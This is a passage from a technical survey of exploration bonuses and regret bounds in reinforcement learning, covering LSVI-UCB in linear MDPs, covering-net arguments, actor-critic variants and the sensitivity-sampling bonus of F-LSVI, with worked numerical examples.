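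This follows the regret proof for linear bandits almost line by line, with $s_t$ replacing the factor $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$. The hard part is now bounding $E$, which is again of order $d\log T$ for linear functions.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) still uses the older count, applying it to $N$ independent draws from a fixed distribution. More data can only shrink the set of functions that fit, so the expected width at a fresh draw after all $N$ observations is no larger than at any earlier stage, and therefore no larger than the average over the stages. If $\gamma$ bounds the summed squared difference between any two functions in the set, the resulting bound on the expected width is of order $\sqrt{\gamma \dim_E / N}$, plus smaller terms and a fluctuation of order $1/\sqrt{N}$.

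In reinforcement learning, the learner often updates its confidence set only between episodes. It can then visit the same wide point at all $H$ steps of an episode before the set shrinks. Osband and Van Roy adjust the count for this and obtain

$$\left( \frac{4\beta_T}{\varepsilon^2} + H \right) \dim_E(\mathcal{F}, \varepsilon)$$

wide steps at most. The sum of the widths over $T = KH$ steps is then at most $1 + HC\dim_E + 4\sqrt{\dim_E\,\beta_T\,T}$, with the dimension taken at scale $1/T$. Only the term that doesn't grow with $\sqrt{T}$ gains a factor of $H$. They use confidence sets for the rewards and transitions to bound the regret of posterior sampling, which plans in a model drawn from the posterior. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020) applies the same definition of the dimension to value functions, with pairs of states and actions as the points.

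## Bonuses in value iteration when targets depend on the data, from 2019

The confidence bounds for bandits do not apply to value iteration, because its regression targets contain value estimates fitted to the same episodes. Jin and colleagues solved this problem for linear models with LSVI-UCB, which adds the elliptical bonus to every regression in least-squares value iteration. It was the first algorithm for linear MDPs with polynomial guarantees on both running time and the amount of data, without further assumptions or a simulator that lets the learner try any state and action.

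### Linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, the learner knows a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features for every state and action. For each step $h$ there are an unknown vector $\theta_h$ and $d$ unknown signed measures $\mu_h$ over the states such that

$$r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta_h, \qquad P_h(\cdot \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu_h(\cdot).$$

The feature vectors have length at most 1, and $\theta_h$ and the vector of total masses $\mu_h(\mathcal{S})$ have length at most $\sqrt d$. Any problem with finitely many states and actions fits this definition, with one feature for each state-action pair. The features can also be mixing weights. If each of two features has its own distribution over next states, an action with features $(0.7, 0.3)$ draws the next state from the first distribution with probability 0.7 and from the second with probability 0.3.

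Linear transitions guarantee completeness. For any function $V$ of the next state,

$$(\mathcal{B}_h V)(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \Big( \theta_h + \int V(s')\, d\mu_h(s') \Big),$$

so the Bellman backup is linear in the features even if $V$ is not. LSVI-UCB needs this, because its value estimates contain a maximum, a square root and a cap. The regret proof uses linearity only for the value functions the algorithm can produce, which is a weaker condition. However, Jin and colleagues show that it is hard to weaken the assumption much in general. Suppose there are finitely many states, each with two actions whose features differ. If the backup of every linear function under every policy is again linear, the transition probabilities must be linear in the features.

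A linear MDP can still have infinitely many unknowns, because $\mu_h$ assigns a separate vector to every state. No finite amount of data can then determine the transition probabilities. The learner instead estimates only the expected next-step value, which takes $d$ numbers.

### LSVI-UCB line by line

Before episode $k$, the learner sets $\hat Q_{H+1} = 0$ and works backwards from step $H$ to step 1. Write $\phi_h^i$ for the features of the state and action at step $h$ of episode $i$. At each step the learner does three things:

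1. It computes the regularised Gram matrix, $\Lambda_h = \lambda I + \sum_{i<k} \phi_h^i (\phi_h^i)^\top$.
2. It fits the targets by ridge regression, $\hat w_h = \Lambda_h^{-1} \sum_{i<k} \phi_h^i \big[ r_h^i + \max_{a'} \hat Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i, a') \big]$.
3. It adds the bonus and caps the result, $\hat Q_h(s,a) = \min\big\{ \hat w_h^\top \phi(s,a) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\; H \big\}$.

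It then plays the episode, always taking the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and stores what it observes.

The quantity $m = 1/(\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi)$ acts as an effective number of observations in the direction $\phi$, and the bonus is $\sqrt{\beta/m}$. The cap is valid because no episode's total reward can exceed $H$. Without the cap, the bonus from each step would raise the targets at the step before, and estimates could far exceed any possible reward. In the first episode the learner has no data, so $\hat w_h = 0$ and the bonus alone determines its choices.

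The learner evaluates $\hat Q$ only at states it has visited, so it doesn't need a table of all states. With $A$ actions, it runs in time of order $d^2AKT$ and uses memory of order $d^2H + dAT$.

In the two-step example from the first section, the greedy learner kept going left forever after an unlucky first trial of action A. LSVI-UCB does not get stuck there, even with a multiplier of $\sqrt\beta = 1$, which is far smaller than the theory requires. With that multiplier, one feature per state-action pair and $\lambda = 1$, the estimates at step 2 after the same three episodes are 0.96 for the left-hand action, 0.71 for A and 0.83 for B. At step 1, they are 1.19 for going left and 1.13 for going right.

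The learner goes left three more times, which lowers the estimate for going left to 1.125, just below the 1.132 for going right. It goes right and tries B in episodes 7 and 11, which lowers the estimate for B to 0.69. It tries A again in episode 14. The bonus for A affects the choice at step 1 because the regression there uses the optimistic value of the right-hand state as a target.

### Why the noise no longer has mean zero

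Write $\hat V_{h+1}(s) = \max_a \hat Q_{h+1}(s,a)$, and let $\bar w$ be the weight vector of its backup, so that $\mathcal{B}_h\hat V_{h+1} = \phi^\top \bar w$. The same algebra as for a linear bandit gives

$$\phi^\top \hat w_h - \phi^\top \bar w = \phi^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} S - \lambda\,\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\bar w, \qquad S = \sum_{i<k} \phi_h^i \Big( \hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i) - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot\mid s_h^i,a_h^i)}\hat V_{h+1}(s') \Big).$$

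The part due to the penalty is small, because $\bar w$ has length at most $2H\sqrt d$. The accumulated noise $S$ is harder to bound. If $\hat V_{h+1}$ were fixed before the data arrived, each difference in the sum would have mean zero and magnitude at most $H$, and the self-normalised inequality would give a bonus multiplier of order $H\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. But $\hat V_{h+1}$ depends on the same states $s_{h+1}^i$ at which the sum evaluates it. The learner has data at those states, so its bonuses are smaller there than elsewhere.

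The resulting error can be large. Suppose $H = 2$ and the only action at step 1 leads to one of a million equally likely states, each with a single action that has a reward of 0. Use one feature per state-action pair again, with $\lambda = \sqrt\beta = 1$. After 1,000 episodes, $\hat V_2$ is 1 at every unvisited state and at most $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ at every visited one. The expected value of $\hat V_2$ after step 1 is therefore about 1.00, but no regression target exceeds 0.71, so all 1,000 noise terms are negative and the fit is too low by about 0.29. For a function fixed in advance, with values between 0 and 1, noise would cause an error of at most about 0.06 with probability 95%.

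This underestimate does no harm here because all the true values are 0. But the standard proof of optimism requires the bonus at step 1 to cover the whole error in estimating the backup of $\hat V_2$.

### A net over optimistic value functions

Jin and colleagues prove the noise bound for every value function the algorithm could produce. It then holds for $\hat V_{h+1}$, however that function depends on the data. Each of these functions has the form

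$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ \max_a \Big( w^\top\phi(s,a) + \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top M \phi(s,a)} \Big),\; H \Big\}, \qquad M = \beta\Lambda^{-1},$$

so a vector $w$ and a matrix $M$ describe it completely. Both are bounded. The length of $w$ is at most $2H\sqrt{dk/\lambda}$, and no eigenvalue of $M$ exceeds $\beta/\lambda$.

As with reward functions in bandits, a union bound over a covering net handles the whole class, this time combined with the self-normalised inequality. If the net has scale $\varepsilon$ and $N_\varepsilon$ members, replacing $\hat V_{h+1}$ with a nearby member changes each noise term by at most $2\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives

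$$S^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}S \;\le\; 4H^2\Big( \frac d2 \log\frac{k+\lambda}{\lambda} + \log\frac{N_\varepsilon}{\delta} \Big) + \frac{8k^2\varepsilon^2}{\lambda}.$$

To count the members, compare the functions with parameters $(w, M)$ and $(w', M')$. Taking a maximum over actions and capping at $H$ never increase the distance between two functions, and $|\sqrt x - \sqrt y| \le \sqrt{|x-y|}$. The functions therefore differ by at most

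$$\lVert w - w' \rVert + \sqrt{\lVert M - M' \rVert_F}$$

at any state, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is enough to cover the vectors at scale $\varepsilon/2$ and the matrices at scale $\varepsilon^2/4$. If $L$ bounds the length of $w$, this gives

$$\log N_\varepsilon \;\le\; d\log\Big(1 + \frac{4L}{\varepsilon}\Big) + d^2\log\Big(1 + \frac{8\sqrt d\,\beta}{\lambda\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

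The $d^2$ is the number of entries in the matrix. A symmetric matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, but counting only those would at best halve the leading term.

Jin and colleagues set $\varepsilon = dH/k$ and $\lambda = 1$. The rounding term is then $8d^2H^2$, and the whole bound is of order $d^2H^2$ up to logarithms. Taking the square root and adding the penalty gives

$$\sqrt\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dT/\delta)}$$

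for a constant $c$. This definition looks circular, because $\beta$ also appears in the covering number. But it appears there only inside a logarithm, so increasing $c$ raises the left-hand side faster than the requirement, and a large enough constant satisfies it.

The bonus therefore increases its own multiplier. Without the matrix in the bonus, the class would have only the $d$ parameters in $w$, and the multiplier would be of order $H\sqrt d$, as for a fixed target.

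For $d = H = 10$, 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithms in the bound add up to about 2,856, of which the matrix contributes 2,657. The multiplier is about 1,170, compared with about 165 for a fixed target. If the ten features stand for ten separate state-action pairs, the bonus for a pair drops below the cap of 10 only after more than 13,600 visits. Every estimate would therefore stay at the cap throughout the 10,000 episodes, and the learner could not tell any two actions apart. The constants in the bound were not tuned.

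### Optimism by backward induction

Write $b_h(s,a)$ for the bonus. With high probability, the fit at every step, state and action is now within $b_h$ of the backup:

$$\left| \hat w_h^\top\phi(s,a) - (\mathcal{B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a) \right| \le b_h(s,a).$$

The rest of the proof of optimism involves no probability. After the last step, $\hat V_{H+1}$ and $V^\star_{H+1}$ are both 0. Suppose that $\hat V_{h+1} \ge V_{h+1}^\star$ at every state. A backup preserves this order, because it only takes an expectation and adds the same reward to both sides. So

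$$\hat w_h^\top\phi + b_h \;\ge\; \mathcal{B}_h\hat V_{h+1} \;\ge\; \mathcal{B}_h V_{h+1}^\star = Q_h^\star .$$

Since $Q_h^\star$ is at most $H$, capping the left-hand side at $H$ keeps it at least $Q_h^\star$. So $\hat Q_h \ge Q_h^\star$ everywhere, and taking the maximum over actions gives $\hat V_h \ge V_h^\star$. Repeating the argument down to step 1 proves optimism for the whole episode.

The bonus at step $h$ has to cover only the regression error at that step. Errors at later steps are already included in $\hat V_{h+1}$, which is optimistic by the induction hypothesis.

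### Unrolling the regret over H steps

By optimism, the regret of episode $k$ is at most $\hat V_1(s_1) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1)$, the gap between what the learner expected and what its policy is worth. Let $g_h$ be this gap at the state $s_h$ that the learner reaches at step $h$. The learner takes the action $a_h$ that maximises $\hat Q_h$, so

$$\hat V_h(s_h) = \hat Q_h(s_h,a_h) \le (\mathcal{B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s_h,a_h) + 2b_h(s_h,a_h).$$

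One bonus is the amount the algorithm added, and the other allows for a fit that was already too high. The true value of the policy satisfies $V_h^{\pi_k}(s_h) = (\mathcal{B}_h V_{h+1}^{\pi_k})(s_h,a_h)$. When we subtract the two, the rewards cancel, leaving

$$g_h \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\,g_{h+1} \mid s_h,a_h\,] + 2b_h(s_h,a_h) \;=\; g_{h+1} + \zeta_{h+1} + 2b_h(s_h,a_h),$$

where $\zeta_{h+1}$ is the difference between the expected gap at the next step and the one the learner actually meets. Since $g_{h+1}$ enters with a coefficient of 1, errors add up over the steps and do not multiply. According to Jin and colleagues, a naive use of linear bandit algorithms in this setting would give regret exponential in $H$.

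Applying the recursion from step 1 to step $H$ and summing over episodes gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) \;\le\; \sum_{k\le K,\;h\le H} \big( \zeta_{h+1}^k + 2\,b_h^k \big),$$

where $b_h^k$ is the bonus at the state and action that the learner visits at step $h$ of episode $k$, and $\zeta_{h+1}^k$ is the value of $\zeta_{h+1}$ in that episode.

The learner computes its value estimates before episode $k$ begins, so they do not depend on the new states. Each $\zeta$ therefore has mean zero given the past, and its magnitude is at most $2H$. The $\zeta$ terms form a martingale difference sequence, so the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality bounds their sum by order $H\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}$ with high probability.

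For the bonuses, the elliptical potential lemma applies to each step $h$ separately. With the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it bounds the sum over the $K$ episodes by $\sqrt{\beta}\sqrt{2dK\log(1+K/d)}$ for $\lambda = 1$. Over $H$ steps, the total is $H$ times as large. Inserting $\sqrt\beta$ of order $dH$ gives a regret of order

$$dH \cdot H\sqrt{dK} \;=\; \sqrt{d^3H^4K} \;=\; \sqrt{d^3H^3T},$$

up to logarithms. One factor of $H$ comes from the range of the values and the other from the number of steps. If $H = 1$, there is no next-step value to cover, and the argument gives the bandit rate of $d\sqrt T$. Later algorithms remove the extra $\sqrt d$ for longer episodes too.

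The bound does not depend on the number of actions or the number of states, which can be infinite. For small problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $d = SA$, it exceeds the best possible rate of $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ by a factor of $SA\sqrt H$. The constants are also large. With $d = H = 10$ and the multiplier from the net, the bound falls below the trivial bound of $KH$ only after about four billion episodes.

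If every episode starts in the same state, a regret bound also shows how much data the learner needs to find a good policy. Choosing one of the $K$ policies at random gives an expected loss equal to the average regret. This is at most $\epsilon$ once $K$ is of order $d^3H^4/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithms. (Jin and colleagues write $H^3$ here, but their regret bound implies $H^4$.)

### Fresh batches and replayed data

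LSVI-UCB reuses all past episodes in every regression. A learner could instead discard old episodes and collect a new batch for each update. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Asad and colleagues, 2026) analyses both options within a single algorithm.

The algorithm is an actor-critic method, which means that it keeps an explicit policy (the actor) alongside the value estimates (the critic). The critic runs least-squares value iteration for the current policy $\pi$. It estimates the value of a state by $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\hat Q(s,a)$, where LSVI-UCB takes a maximum. The actor then multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta\hat Q(s,a))$ for a small step size $\eta$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Finally, it fits a policy of the form

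$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(x(s,a)^\top\vartheta\big)$$

to the outcome, where $x$ is a second set of $d_x$ known features. The main version of the algorithm obtains optimism by adding random noise to the critic, but an appendix analyses the elliptical bonus. The results for the bonus are as follows, up to constants and logarithms:

| | Fresh batches | Replayed data |
|---|---|---|
| Data for each update | $N$ new episodes from the current policy | all past episodes, one from each policy |
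| What the net must cover | value estimates | value estimates and policies |
| Logarithm of the covering number | $d^2$ | $d^2 + d_x$ |
| Bonus multiplier $\sqrt\beta$ | $dH$ | $H\sqrt{d^2 + d_x}$ |
| Episodes for a loss of $\epsilon$ | $d^3H^8/\epsilon^4$ | $(d^3 + d\,d_x)H^4/\epsilon^2$ |

Both loss guarantees also include an error for fitting the actor, which depends on how well the features $x$ can represent the value estimates.

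Fresh data do not restore the smaller multiplier of $H\sqrt d$. The learner chooses its policy before it collects the batch, but it uses the same batch for the regressions at all $H$ steps, so $\hat V_{h+1}$ depends on the next states in the regression at step $h$. The net must therefore cover the value estimates, including the matrix in the bonus. A separate batch for each step would make every target a fixed function and reduce the multiplier to $H\sqrt d$, but each update would need $H$ batches.

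When the learner replays data, its current policy also depends on the episodes in the regression, because the learner chose that policy after seeing them. The estimated value of a state combines this policy with $\hat Q$, so the net must cover both. LSVI-UCB also replays data, but it avoids the additional term because its greedy policy is a function of $\hat Q$ alone. Taking a maximum over actions does not increase distances, so a net for $\hat Q$ is enough.

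Fitting the actor keeps the class of policies small. Without this step, the policy after $k$ updates would depend on the sum of $k$ capped estimates, and the number of parameters needed to describe it could grow with $k$. Lin and colleagues note that earlier authors controlled this growth by changing the algorithm, for example by adding an initial exploration phase without rewards or by updating the bonus matrix infrequently.

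Using more policy features can reduce the fitting error by representing the value estimates better, but with replayed data it also increases the bonus. For $d = 10$, the multiplier is about $14H$ with 100 policy features and about $100H$ with 10,000. With fresh batches, it stays on the order of $10H$ in both cases.

Even so, replay needs far less data for small $\epsilon$. Take $d = H = 10$, $d_x = 100$ and $\epsilon = 1$, which is a tenth of the largest possible total reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, fresh batches require $10^{11}$ episodes and replay requires $2 \times 10^7$. With fresh batches, the learner needs on the order of $H^4/\epsilon^2$ updates. For each update, it collects about $d^3H^4/\epsilon^2$ episodes and then discards them.

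Once the critic meets certain conditions, the rest of the analysis is the same whether the critic learns from fresh or replayed data. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* makes these conditions explicit for problems with safety constraints. The estimate at each step must be at least the backup of the next-step estimate under the current policy, and the estimated values must be close to the true ones and satisfy certain size limits. The paper also relaxes the requirement on the policy features. Adding the same number to the values of all actions in a state leaves the updated policy unchanged, so the features need to represent only the differences between actions. This can reduce the fitting error without adding features.

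Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, find the same gap between $\epsilon^{-4}$ and $\epsilon^{-2}$ for a wider range of objectives. These are concave functions of how often a policy visits each state and action, such as the entropy of the visits. The learner must therefore estimate the visit frequencies of its current policy, and it cannot average over old episodes because they came from other policies. Lin et al. estimate the frequencies with another regression and prove a bound that holds for all policies in the class.

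For linear MDPs, the estimated transition model has a non-zero vector for every distinct next state in the data. A net over all such models would grow with the data, and so would the bonus. The analysis avoids this by comparing the estimated rewards and values with those under the true transition model, which does not depend on the data. The resulting concentration bound does not depend on the number of states or stored episodes.

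## Keeping the bonus simple for general function classes, 2019 to 2021

The proof for LSVI-UCB depends on linearity in two ways. First, the Bellman backup of every optimistic estimate is linear in the features, so the regression can fit it. Second, a vector and a matrix describe each estimate, so a small net covers all of them. Either property can fail for a richer function class.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Linear Function Approximation*, extended the proof to value functions of the form $g(\phi(s,a)^\top w)$, where $g$ is a known link function. They scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1. The optimistic estimates then have the form

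$$\min\Big\{ 1,\; g(\phi^\top w) + \gamma\sqrt{\phi^\top A\,\phi} \Big\},$$

where $w$ has length at most 1, $\gamma$ lies between 0 and a limit $\Gamma$, and $A$ is a positive semidefinite matrix with no eigenvalue above 1. Their assumption, optimistic closure, is that the Bellman backup of every such function is again a generalised linear function, with no bonus and no cap.

Every linear MDP satisfies optimistic closure with $g(z) = z$, because all backups are linear there. The converse is false, as Wang and colleagues show with a two-step example. Each episode starts in a state with a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and features $(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ for both actions. The environment then moves with certainty to a state with features $\alpha x$, where $x = (0.1/\Gamma,\, 0.1/\Gamma)$, and the learner receives a reward of $0.1\alpha/\Gamma$ there. At the second step, every optimistic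 estimate equals

$$\alpha\big( x^\top w + \gamma\sqrt{x^\top A x} \big) = c\,\alpha$$

for some constant $c$, because the features are too small for the cap to matter. This is linear in $(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$, so the assumption holds.

In a linear MDP, however, the starting state with $\alpha = 1/2$ would have to lead to the successors of $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ with probability 1/2 each, because its features are the average of theirs. Here it always leads to a third state. A next-step value of $\alpha^2$ would have a nonlinear backup, but the algorithm never produces such a value. Jin and colleagues' result that closure forces linear transitions doesn't apply to this example, because it requires finitely many states and two actions with different features in each state.

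The algorithm is LSVI-UCB with $g$ in the regression and the same elliptical bonus, except that the bonus multiplier gains a factor of $r$, the ratio of the largest slope of $g$ to the smallest. A vector, a number and a matrix still describe every estimate, so the size of the net is of no larger order than before. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ up to logarithms, as for LSVI-UCB. Wang and colleagues point out that their regret decomposition does not use the generalised linear form, and they ask whether an algorithm could use the decomposition with an arbitrary function class.

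### A bonus that depends on the whole dataset

Ruosong Wang, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Lin Yang gave such an algorithm, F-LSVI, in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*. It takes a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions with values between 0 and $H+1$ and needs no features. It assumes completeness, meaning that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the backup $\mathcal{B}V$ of every function $V$ from states to $[0,H]$. For linear classes this is equivalent to the linear MDP assumption, so it is stronger than optimistic closure. It is not enough for $\mathcal{F}$ to contain the backups of its own members, because an estimate with a bonus added usually lies outside $\mathcal{F}$.

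F-LSVI also assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities are the same at every step, so each regression can pool the data from all steps:

$$\hat f_h = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \sum_{i<k}\sum_{j=1}^{H} \Big( f(s_j^i,a_j^i) - r_j^i - \hat V_{h+1}(s_{j+1}^i) \Big)^2 .$$

The optimistic estimate is $\hat Q_h = \min\{\hat f_h + b_h,\, H\}$. The natural choice for the bonus $b_h$ is the width of the confidence set

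$$\Big\{ f\in\mathcal{F} : \lVert f - \hat f_h\rVert_Z^2 \le \beta \Big\}, \qquad \lVert f\rVert_Z^2 = \sum_{z\in Z} f(z)^2,$$

where $Z$ contains all past state-action pairs. If the set contains the backup of $\hat V_{h+1}$, the width is at least the regression error.

The difficulty is finding a $\beta$ for which it does. As with LSVI-UCB, $\hat V_{h+1}$ depends on the data, so the proof needs a union bound over every next-step value function the algorithm could produce. Each of these functions contains a bonus that depends on up to $T$ past points. If we round each point to one of $N$ representatives, there can be as many as $N^T$ datasets, so the logarithm of the number of possible bonuses can be as large as $T\log N$. The union bound then requires a $\beta$ of order $H^2T\log N$. But the functions take values between 0 and $H+1$, so the squared difference between any two, summed over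 $T$ points, is at most $T(H+1)^2$. A confidence set with such a large $\beta$ excludes almost nothing, and the bonus never shrinks.

For linear classes, the Gram matrix summarises any number of points in $d^2$ entries, but a general class has no such matrix. F-LSVI instead summarises the data with a small weighted sample of the points.

### Sampling points by their sensitivity

The sample must preserve the distance $\lVert f-f'\rVert_Z$ between every two functions in the class, at least roughly. Some points matter more for this than others. The sensitivity of a point $z$ is the largest share it contributes to any squared distance:

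$$\mathrm{sens}(z) = \max_{\substack{f,f'\in\mathcal{F}\\ \lVert f-f'\rVert_Z^2\ge\lambda}} \frac{(f(z)-f'(z))^2}{\lVert f-f'\rVert_Z^2}.$$

The small constant $\lambda$ excludes pairs of functions that almost agree on all the data. Sensitivity comes from work on compressing datasets for clustering. For linear functions, it is the leverage score from statistics, $\phi^\top(\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top)^{-1}\phi$.

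Suppose the learner has tried action $a$ a billion times and action $b$ 1,000 times, and the functions can take any values at the two actions. If two functions differ only at $b$, each trial of $b$ contributes 1/1,000 of the distance between them, so its sensitivity is 1/1,000. By the same reasoning, each trial of $a$ has a sensitivity of one billionth.

F-LSVI computes its bonus in three stages:

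1. It keeps each point $z$ with a probability $p_z$ of about $288\ln(4N/\delta)\cdot\mathrm{sens}(z)$, or 1 if this is larger, where $N$ is the size of a fine net for $\mathcal{F}$. A point that it keeps gets a weight of $1/p_z$.
2. It replaces the centre $\hat f_h$ with the nearest member of a net for $\mathcal{F}$, and each kept point with the nearest member of a net for state-action pairs. Two pairs count as close if every function in $\mathcal{F}$ has nearly the same value at both.
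3. It returns the width of the confidence set around the new centre, measured on the weighted sample, with squared radius $3\beta+2$.

If the sample turns out too large, which is unlikely, the algorithm discards it and uses the width of the whole class.

In the example with two actions, if the net has $N = 1{,}000$ functions and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor $288\ln(4N/\delta)$ is about 3,715. The algorithm keeps all 1,000 trials of $b$, each with weight 1, and about 3,700 of the billion trials of $a$, each with a weight of about 269,000.

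A uniform sample of the same size would have a more than 99% chance of containing no trial of $b$. Functions that differ only at $b$ would then look identical, and the bonus at $b$ would return to its maximum, as if the learner had never tried it. If the sample did contain one trial of $b$, its weight would be over 200,000 instead of the correct total of 1,000, and the bonus would be about 15 times too small. For uniform sampling to guarantee the same accuracy at $b$ as sensitivity sampling, the formula would require keeping the whole dataset.

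The weights make the sampled squared distance between any two fixed functions correct on average. Sampling by sensitivity limits its variance, because no kept point can contribute more than a small fraction of the true squared distance. Bernstein's inequality bounds the error for one pair of functions, and a union bound over pairs in the net extends this to all of $\mathcal{F}$. With high probability, every sampled squared distance is between 1/2 and 3/2 times the true one, apart from an additive error of at most 1/2.

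Together with the rounding, this gives

$$w_\beta(s,a) \;\le\; b_h(s,a) \;\le\; w_{9\beta+12}(s,a),$$

where $w_\beta$ is the width on the full dataset with squared radius $\beta$. The bonus is therefore large enough for the optimism proof. It is also not much larger than necessary. For linear functions, whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\beta$, it is at most about three times the original width.

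### The sum of the sensitivities

The expected size of the sample is at most proportional to the sum of the sensitivities. In the example, the billion trials of $a$ contribute 1 to the sum and the 1,000 trials of $b$ contribute another 1, so the sum is 2 however often the learner repeats the actions. For linear functions, the leverage scores sum to at most $d$. Lemma 1 in the F-LSVI paper covers any class:

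$$\sum_{z\in Z}\mathrm{sens}(z) \;\le\; 4\dim_E\!\big(\mathcal{F},\, \lambda/|Z|\big)\,\log\!\frac{(H+1)^2|Z|}{\lambda}\,\ln|Z| .$$

The proof reuses the bins from the analysis of the eluder dimension. For each point $z$, $L(z)$ is the squared difference at $z$ between the two functions that attain the maximum in the definition of sensitivity. Points with $L(z)\le\lambda/|Z|$ have a sensitivity of at most $1/|Z|$, so together they contribute at most 1. The other points are sorted into groups, each with $L(z)$ between some $u$ and $2u$. The number of groups is the first logarithm in the lemma.

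Within a group, go through the points in any order and put each one in the first bin whose contents it is $\sqrt u$-independent of. A point in bin $j$ is then $\sqrt u$-dependent on the contents of each of the $j-1$ earlier bins. Its two functions differ by more than $\sqrt u$ at $z$, so their squared differences must sum to more than $u$ on each of those bins. Therefore

$$\mathrm{sens}(z) \;\le\; \frac{L(z)}{(j-1)u + L(z)} \;\le\; \frac{2u}{(j-1)u+2u} \;\le\; \frac2j .$$

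The definition of the eluder dimension implies that no bin holds more than $\dim_E$ points. A group therefore contributes at most about $\dim_E\sum_j 2/j$, which is of order $\dim_E\ln|Z|$. The published proof uses $u$ as the scale of the eluder dimension where it should use $\sqrt u$. This error doesn't affect the stated bound, because the dimension never increases as the scale grows, and the bound uses the dimension at the smaller scale $\lambda/|Z|$.

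The bound can be loose. The 1,000 trials of $b$ go into 1,000 different bins, because an action always depends on itself. The proof bounds their total by $\sum_j 2/j \approx 15$, while the true total is 1.

Multiplying the lemma by the factor in the sampling probability shows that the sample has at most of order $\dim_E\cdot\log N(\mathcal{F})$ distinct points, up to logarithms of $T$. Each is one of $N(\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A})$ rounded state-action pairs with a weight of limited size. If $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of all bonuses the algorithm can produce, then, again up to logarithms,

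$$\log|\mathcal{W}| \;\lesssim\; \dim_E(\mathcal{F})\cdot\log N(\mathcal{F})\cdot\log N(\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}),$$

which replaces the $T\log N$ of the unsampled bonus.

### The regret bound for F-LSVI

For a next-step value function fixed in advance, the argument for bandits gives a squared radius of order $H^2\log(N(\mathcal{F})/\delta)$. The union bound over possible value functions adds $\log|\mathcal{W}|$ to the logarithm. The resulting squared radius is

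$$\beta = c\,H^2\,\log^2\!\frac T\delta\;\dim_E\!\Big(\mathcal{F},\frac{\delta}{T^3}\Big)\,\ln\frac{N(\mathcal{F},\delta/T^2)}{\delta}\,\log\frac{N(\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A},\delta/T)\,T}{\delta}$$

for a constant $c$.

As for LSVI-UCB, the regret is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the path, plus random fluctuations of order $H\sqrt T$, because that argument does not depend on the form of the bonus. By the sum-of-widths lemma, the bonuses add up to order $\sqrt{\dim_E\,\beta\,T}$. Since $\beta$ also contains the eluder dimension, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret is at most of order

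$$\sqrt{\dim_E^2(\mathcal{F})\cdot\log N(\mathcal{F})\cdot\log N(\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A})\cdot H^2T},$$

up to logarithms of $T/\delta$. In a bandit, the same class has only one factor of the eluder dimension and no term for the number of state-action pairs. The additional factors come from covering the bonus.

For $d$-dimensional linear functions, the eluder dimension and the logarithms of both covering numbers are of order $d$, so the bound is $\sqrt{d^4H^2T}$. It differs from the LSVI-UCB bound in two ways:

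| | LSVI-UCB | F-LSVI, general proof | F-LSVI, linear proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What describes a bonus | $d\times d$ matrix | order $d^2$ points | order $d$ points |
| $\log$ of the number of bonuses | $d^2$ | $d^3$ | $d^2$ |
| Squared radius $\beta$ | $d^2H^2$ | $d^3H^2$ | $d^2H^2$ |
| Data in each regression | one step | all steps | all steps |
| Regret | $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ | $\sqrt{d^4H^2T}$ | $\sqrt{d^3H^2T}$ |

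The extra $\sqrt d$ in the general proof comes from the sample size. Keeping the distances accurate for all pairs of functions requires a union bound over a net, which multiplies the sample size by $\log N(\mathcal{F})$, or $d$. For linear functions, a matrix Chernoff bound controls all directions at once, so about $d$ points are enough. No comparable tool is available for general classes, and *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* leaves reducing the sample size as an open problem.

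F-LSVI avoids the extra factor of $\sqrt H$ by pooling data across the steps of an episode. Its bonuses form a single sum over all $T$ steps, of order $\sqrt{d\beta T}$. LSVI-UCB allows different dynamics at every step, so it adds up $H$ separate sums of bonuses, each over $K$ episodes, for a total of order $H\sqrt{d\beta K} = \sqrt{dH\beta T}$. F-LSVI's smaller total depends on the stronger assumption that the dynamics are the same at every step, so it does not make F-LSVI the better algorithm for linear problems.

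With $S$ states, $A$ actions and no further structure, the bound is $\sqrt{S^3A^3H^2T}$. The best possible rate for dynamics that are the same at every step is $\sqrt{HSAT}$, which is smaller by a factor of $SA\sqrt H$.

The constants are also enormous. The algorithm's limit on the number of distinct points in the sample is

$$6912\,\dim_E\,\log\frac{64H^2T^2}{\delta}\,\ln T\,\ln\frac{4N(\mathcal{F})}{\delta}.$$

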